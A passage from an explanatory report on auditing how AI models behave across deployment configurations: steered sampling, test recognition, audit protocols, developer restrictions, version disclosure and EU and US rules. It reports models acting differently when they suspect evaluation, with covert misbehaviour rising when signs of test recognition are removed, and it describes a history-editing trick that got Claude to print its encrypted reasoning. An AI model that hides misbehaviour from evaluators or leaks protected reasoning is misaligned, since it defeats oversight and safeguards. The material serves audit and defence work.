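But customers can't select WILT's altered sampling in an ordinary product, so an answer produced with it doesn't yet show that they can reach the behavior. For six combinations of model and behavior, Skapars and Manino checked how many ordinary answers it would take for the best one to match the average score of an answer steered by WILT. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The steered scores predicted this number poorly. On Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts, but matching them took 63 ordinary answers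 for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

The ordinary samples were also different texts from the steered ones. WILT's answers had a geometric mean probability of about 40% per token, higher than plain BLOOM's. At that average, a particular 100-token answer still has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁰. Almost any specific long answer is that unlikely, so this number can't show how often the model would express the same harmful content in other words.

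To check whether a harmful answer produced under steering also occurs in deployment, an auditor can turn off the steering, restore the real system prompt and sampling settings, and send the same kind of user messages many times. Each run has to start from the beginning of the conversation, because the later user messages responded to steered answers that the model might never have given otherwise. If 3,000 of these runs produce no harmful answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 in that scenario. The steered transcript may still be useful for training a monitor.

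Skapars and Manino tested only small models, with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights. WILT also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on services that return only text. Like any search, it gives only a lower bound.

### Models that recognize tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

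A model that considers the possibility of a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is in one, or changed its behavior. But suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate will be

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

In real use, where the model might treat its input as a test only 5% of the time, the rate would be 9.55%. A larger test sample would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct its difference from the rate in real use.

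A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort comparisons between configurations. If the same model suspected a test in half of the runs with a different set of tools, its measured rate there would be 5.5%. The model would look four times as dangerous with the second set of tools, even if the only difference was that those tools seemed more authentic.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* summarizes experiments on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing signs that the model had recognized a test raised the rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

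In other tests, a model's suspicion that it is being tested may raise the measured rate. A model that thinks a target is simulated may be more willing to attack it, which is one reason GPT-6 Astra's attack rate in AISI's simulated challenges is hard to interpret. An auditor therefore can't correct for suspicion by raising every measured rate.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those from Deployment Simulation and 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests. The clues were often as simple as an exam-style question. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built realistic simulations of coding work inside an AI company, and the models they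 tested did little better than chance at distinguishing these from real use.

It is harder to make tests realistic when searching for the worst case. Replayed conversations are realistic, but the most dangerous configurations may have no traffic to replay. The auditor then has to invent a scenario, and a capable model may detect that it is artificial.

### A protocol for an audit

An audit can combine these methods, since each covers some of what the others miss. For the 9,600-configuration example, the audit could go as follows.

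1. List every setting, its permitted values, its default and who can change it. Include settings that customers never see, such as precision, cache compression and the filters around the model. Remove combinations that the service doesn't allow. Before testing, decide who or what will judge the answers and how high a probability of harm counts as reachable.

2. Draw about 300 configurations in proportion to their use, and replay real conversations in them where privacy rules permit. Take extra samples from small, risky groups of customers and correct the average afterwards. This gives an estimate of the harm that users encounter now.

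3. Run the 40-test array, with several wordings of each type of system prompt and at least 59 answers to each request. With 100 requests and one wording each, that comes to 236,000 answers. For agents, also test all 160 combinations of system prompt, tool set and effort level, because these largely determine what an agent can do and how far it gets.

4. Search near the configurations with the highest rates of harm, and near those whose tools could do the most damage even if they have caused no trouble so far. Set the budget in advance, so that a few early failures to find anything don't end the search. Use simulated tools for dangerous actions, and repeat every discovery under a configuration that a customer could really choose.

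5. Report the results for each configuration as well as the average, including the number of answers and how often the model suspected a test. List the combinations that nobody tested too.

6. Retest after every change, starting with the failures already found. A new model or a new filter calls for the whole array again. A sixth set of tools needs only eight more tests, one for each type of system prompt, to cover its pairs with every other setting.

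Auditors should also repeat the usage sample on a schedule, even if nobody has announced a change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt.

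## What do developers restrict and disclose, and what must they test?

A developer that can't test every configuration can withdraw some of them. Doing so can't make the worst case worse, but it doesn't show how much the worst case has improved, and it works only for settings the developer still controls. Customers also choose which model to use, so the configuration space includes every older model still on sale.

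### OpenAI's fine-tuning platform

Withdrawing fine-tuning removes a huge number of configurations at once. OpenAI is withdrawing it in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it cut off those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

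Existing fine-tuned models will remain available as long as their base models do. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down on January 14, 2027, so a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned just before the deadline would normally be available for little more than a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

OpenAI doesn't cite safety or any other reason for the closure in its timetable. In the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer who quoted the company's email guessed that the aim was to save money.

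The timetable covers only OpenAI's self-serve platform. Microsoft documents its own fine-tuning service on Azure, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

### Anthropic's sampling settings and prefill

Anthropic stopped supporting prefill in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. In April, with Opus 4.7, it also stopped accepting non-default values for temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends steering the model with prompts instead, and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. These reasons are practical, so the change does not count as a safety measure.

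Restricting sampling settings and prefill helps an auditor by ruling out some known ways to get harmful answers. Lin and colleagues found far more harmful answers on one open-weight model when they switched from its default sampling settings to top-k, and Kuo and colleagues used prefill to get past published defenses. Customers of the newer Claude models can't do either. But if the fixed settings leave some randomness, they could still get a rare harmful answer by sending the same request many times.

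Some older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept these settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also accepts sampling parameters. Since November, its text has carried a hidden watermark that marks it as AI-generated, but Anthropic says the watermark may be missing when a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer buys access. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Opus 4.7 rejects the temperature setting too, according to a reply in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. OpenRouter (2026), which passes requests on to many companies' models, silently ignores the setting. A tester who compared temperatures 0 and 1 through OpenRouter would test one configuration twice, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on safety.

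Anthropic says Opus 5.5 also no longer lets customers turn reasoning off or force the model to call a tool. Forced tool calls matter because Claude scored well in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment partly because it used its tools less often than other models did. A business can still tell the model in a prompt when to use a tool, so the restriction makes that configuration harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

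### Restrictions with a stated security reason

Anthropic does sometimes give security as the reason. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a change meant to hinder *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's output. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, and the customer sends them back with each new message so that the model can continue from them. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that precedes one of these blocks. Anthropic is concerned that a model trained on such reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

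The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If they aren't, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 and, on four other models, to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. It also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

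A customer can rewrite an agent's history, but the agent then continues without its earlier reasoning. An audit can therefore exclude the combination of altered history and original reasoning, but not altered history without that reasoning.

A restriction on web access targets harmful actions more directly. Since October, agents on Anthropic's managed service have been able to fetch a web page only if its address already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. An address that appears only in the model's own writing doesn't count. This prevents an agent that has read confidential files from leaking their contents by writing them into a new web address and fetching it. The rule covers only the web fetch tool, so a business that gives the agent another way onto the internet has to add its own limits.

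### Is the tested model the one that customers get?

A restriction or a test result is useful to outsiders only if they know which system it applies to. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies for what it calls a *chain of custody* between a published safety evaluation and the running service. To pass, a provider had to identify the exact version it evaluated, show customers which version was answering them, and explain which changes in behavior would lead it to test again or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 met all three requirements.

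The study also ran four small probes to show why this matters. The first looked at cases where a model steers a harmful request toward something safer without refusing, which a test that counts refusals would miss. The second compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer a model. The third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated the same prompts for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behavior could vary in all these ways. No public information tied the services to a specific evaluated version, so the probes couldn't establish whether a difference came from the weights, a filter, the hosting software or something else.

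Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, show where the chain usually breaks. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models.

| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes which version each general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
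| Lets an outsider confirm that the running model is the evaluated one | 0 |

A developer can test a model extensively without disclosing which version the results describe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers select dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't match its names to those versions. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, after which outsiders won't be able to repeat the tests on it through the standard API.

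General model names are particularly unreliable for identifying which version was tested. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over 19 months, so a safety score published under that name could apply to any of them. Versions are even harder to identify in chat apps, because none of the seven developers with both an app and an API disclosed which dated version the app used.

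Anthropic was the partial exception. It names a fixed version of Claude Opus 4.7 and says it ran its evaluations on the final model. However, some of its results on dangerous abilities are the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is sensible for a worst-case audit because it makes underestimating the model less likely, but that part of the card describes something customers can't use.

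One person scored the developers, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring them. Abraham and Bucknall measured only what companies make public, so a low score doesn't show that a company fails to track its versions internally.

Even when an auditor specifies a fixed model version, a different model may answer. Anthropic has a test feature that automatically sends refused requests to another model. For example, when the cybersecurity filter on Opus 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. An auditor who tests Opus 5 with this feature on is testing both models and the rule for switching between them.

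### Checking from the outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect a mismatch by comparing answers. *The name is not the model* describes a test of one model name through two access routes, where the safety result for one route didn't hold for the other. This doesn't establish that the routes used different weights, because a different filter or hidden instruction could have the same effect, but the difference in safety affects the customer whatever its cause.

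A provider could make such checks easier by returning the log-probability of each token in the answer. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, used only these log-probabilities to test whether an outsider could detect that a service was running a descendant of a known model, such as a fine-tuned copy. Across 182 model variants, their method ranked a true descendant above an unrelated variant from the same family 85% to 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It couldn't determine which descendant was running, so an outsider could use it to suspect a substitution but not to confirm that a service is using the approved version.

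A dishonest provider could also use the approved model for the audit and another for customers. *Trust from afar* studied this with variants of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A well-chosen mix of questions exposed one switching scheme immediately, but the paper concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching. It proposes adding a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. An auditor would still need evidence about the filters and tools around the model.

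Contracts can also hinder outside checks. Six of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the second-highest raw score for transparency, bans benchmarking explicitly. The other five have broader rules against using their services to build competing products.

### Which configurations system cards report

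Developers publish much of their testing in *system cards*, long reports that accompany a new model. Three cards from July to September 2026 show that developers examine more than one configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic also published a card for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI (2026) published one for GPT-6 Astra.

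| Setting | Model | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Releases the model in two forms; Fable has extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity |
| System prompt | Opus 5 | Handled harmful requests better with the prompt from Anthropic's chat app than through the API with no system prompt |
| Tools | Opus 5 | Tested malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing |
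| Further training | Opus 5 | A helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself |
| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | Added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents built on the model |

The system prompt result is the most useful for customers. A business that uses the API without a system prompt gets the weaker of the two configurations, and a business whose prompt has no safety instructions might too. A score from Anthropic's chat app doesn't apply to either business. xAI reported the same pattern for Grok 4, so it probably isn't specific to Claude.

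Each of these comparisons concerns one kind of setting, so they would miss effects like the one in Litvak's experiment with phishing emails, where two instructions that each helped alone did worse together.

Some published conclusions also depend explicitly on the configuration. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI rates this ability "Critical" in its safety framework and strengthened its protections in response. A business that withholds those tools limits what the model can do, but the rating is still the right starting point for an audit of customers who can supply them.

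System cards can change after release. OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations on September 22 and added the appendix on dots a week later. Anyone who cites a score from the card therefore needs to record the card's date as well as the model version.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most extensive legal requirements. Its AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet those duties, and European Commission guidelines explain when someone who modifies a model takes on duties of their own. In the United States, California's SB 53 is binding, but federal testing guidance is voluntary.

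| Rule | Status | Does it require tests beyond the default configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Binding since August 2, 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2, 2026 | Requires adversarial testing, but doesn't list settings |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Yes, for companies that sign its safety chapter |
| Commission guidelines on modified models | Explain how the Commission reads the Act; published July 2025 | No; they concern who counts as a provider |
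| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 1, 2026 | Prescribes no particular test |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary | No binding requirement |

The Code comes closest to asking for an audit of configurations. It asks signatories to draw out a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, and to reduce the risk that the model hides what it can do. Its examples of what to adjust include the computing power used for each answer, the scaffold, the tools, the prompts and fine-tuning. The tests should at least match what relevant attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Testing only the default chat configuration wouldn't meet that standard for a model sold to run agents.

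But the Code doesn't require an upper bound on harm, or a sample drawn from all the configurations customers can choose. Testing based on "expected use" could also miss some configurations, because a developer could reasonably fail to foresee an efficiency prompt like the one in Litvak's experiment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

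Customers who modify a model are mostly outside these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so five passes over ten examples of 500 tokens, on a model with 100 billion weights, would take about

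6 × 10¹¹ × 25,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations

The threshold is nearly 700 million times higher than this, yet Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples for their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Computing power is a reasonable sign that someone has built a substantially new model, but a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to the system around the model, such as a new filter or system prompt.

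California's SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

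SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to testing fine-tuned versions, skipping those tests could break the law, but a developer that never makes the promise has no such duty. The law also concerns catastrophes, defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't require tests for most of the failures that an ordinary customer's configuration might cause.

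NIST, the federal standards agency, has asked developers in draft guidance to measure the risk of misuse before release. Both the guidance and the government's pre-release checks are voluntary.

### Cost, secrecy and a proposal for when to test again

Developers change their services constantly, so requiring full testing after every system prompt edit would be expensive and would discourage small improvements. Rules that refer to "material" or "substantial" changes avoid this problem, but Abraham and Bucknall find that such rules seldom tie those words to clear thresholds of behavior.

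Under one proposal, a developer's duty would depend on the kind of change. A large shift in ability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component around the model, such as its system prompt, filters or tools, would require only an entry in a public log by a set deadline.

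A log entry takes little effort, and it would have helped outsiders studying Grok in July 2025, when the published prompts lacked one of the lines that xAI later blamed. It wouldn't have prevented the failure, because nobody at xAI had intended to restore those instructions. The drift test might have caught the failure sooner if its prompts had included the kind of thread Grok was replying to. Developers could tune their models to pass a fixed set of prompts, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the set regularly or keeping some prompts private.

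Broader testing also costs more for some products than for others. The 236,000 answers in the example audit's 40-test array would cost under $1,700 at the price per run that Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their short agent tests, which a large developer can easily afford. Long agent tasks cost more, and tests of biological or hacking skills need experts as well as computing time. Cost is a fair reason to repeat those tests less often, but it hardly justifies testing a chatbot only at its default settings.

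A more serious objection to disclosure is that publishing every filter setting could help attackers find gaps, and revealing a model's full reasoning could help competitors copy the model. But withholding that information leaves outside auditors with less evidence for judging whether a model was hiding something or recognized a test.

Developers can, however, identify a configuration without revealing its contents. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files do. An evaluator can record the code during a test and check later whether it has changed. Another host, Together AI, publishes the numerical precision it uses for each model. Abraham and Bucknall take these examples as evidence that the missing links are mostly a matter of choice. The evidence is convincing for version labels, but a customer still has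 to trust the company to report the label honestly.

A developer can show genuinely sensitive details to a regulator instead of the public. Signatories of the EU Code send their full safety reports to the Commission's AI Office and may publish shorter versions. SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets and security details, but they must justify the omissions as far as they safely can and keep the complete documents for five years.

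Independent testers would still need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, which could depend on open methods, a noncommercial purpose and notice to the provider. Developers and testers might both worry that advance notice, unlike the other conditions, would let a developer prepare the service for the test. An auditor could reduce that risk by announcing a long testing period without disclosing the day, the account or the configurations it plans to use.
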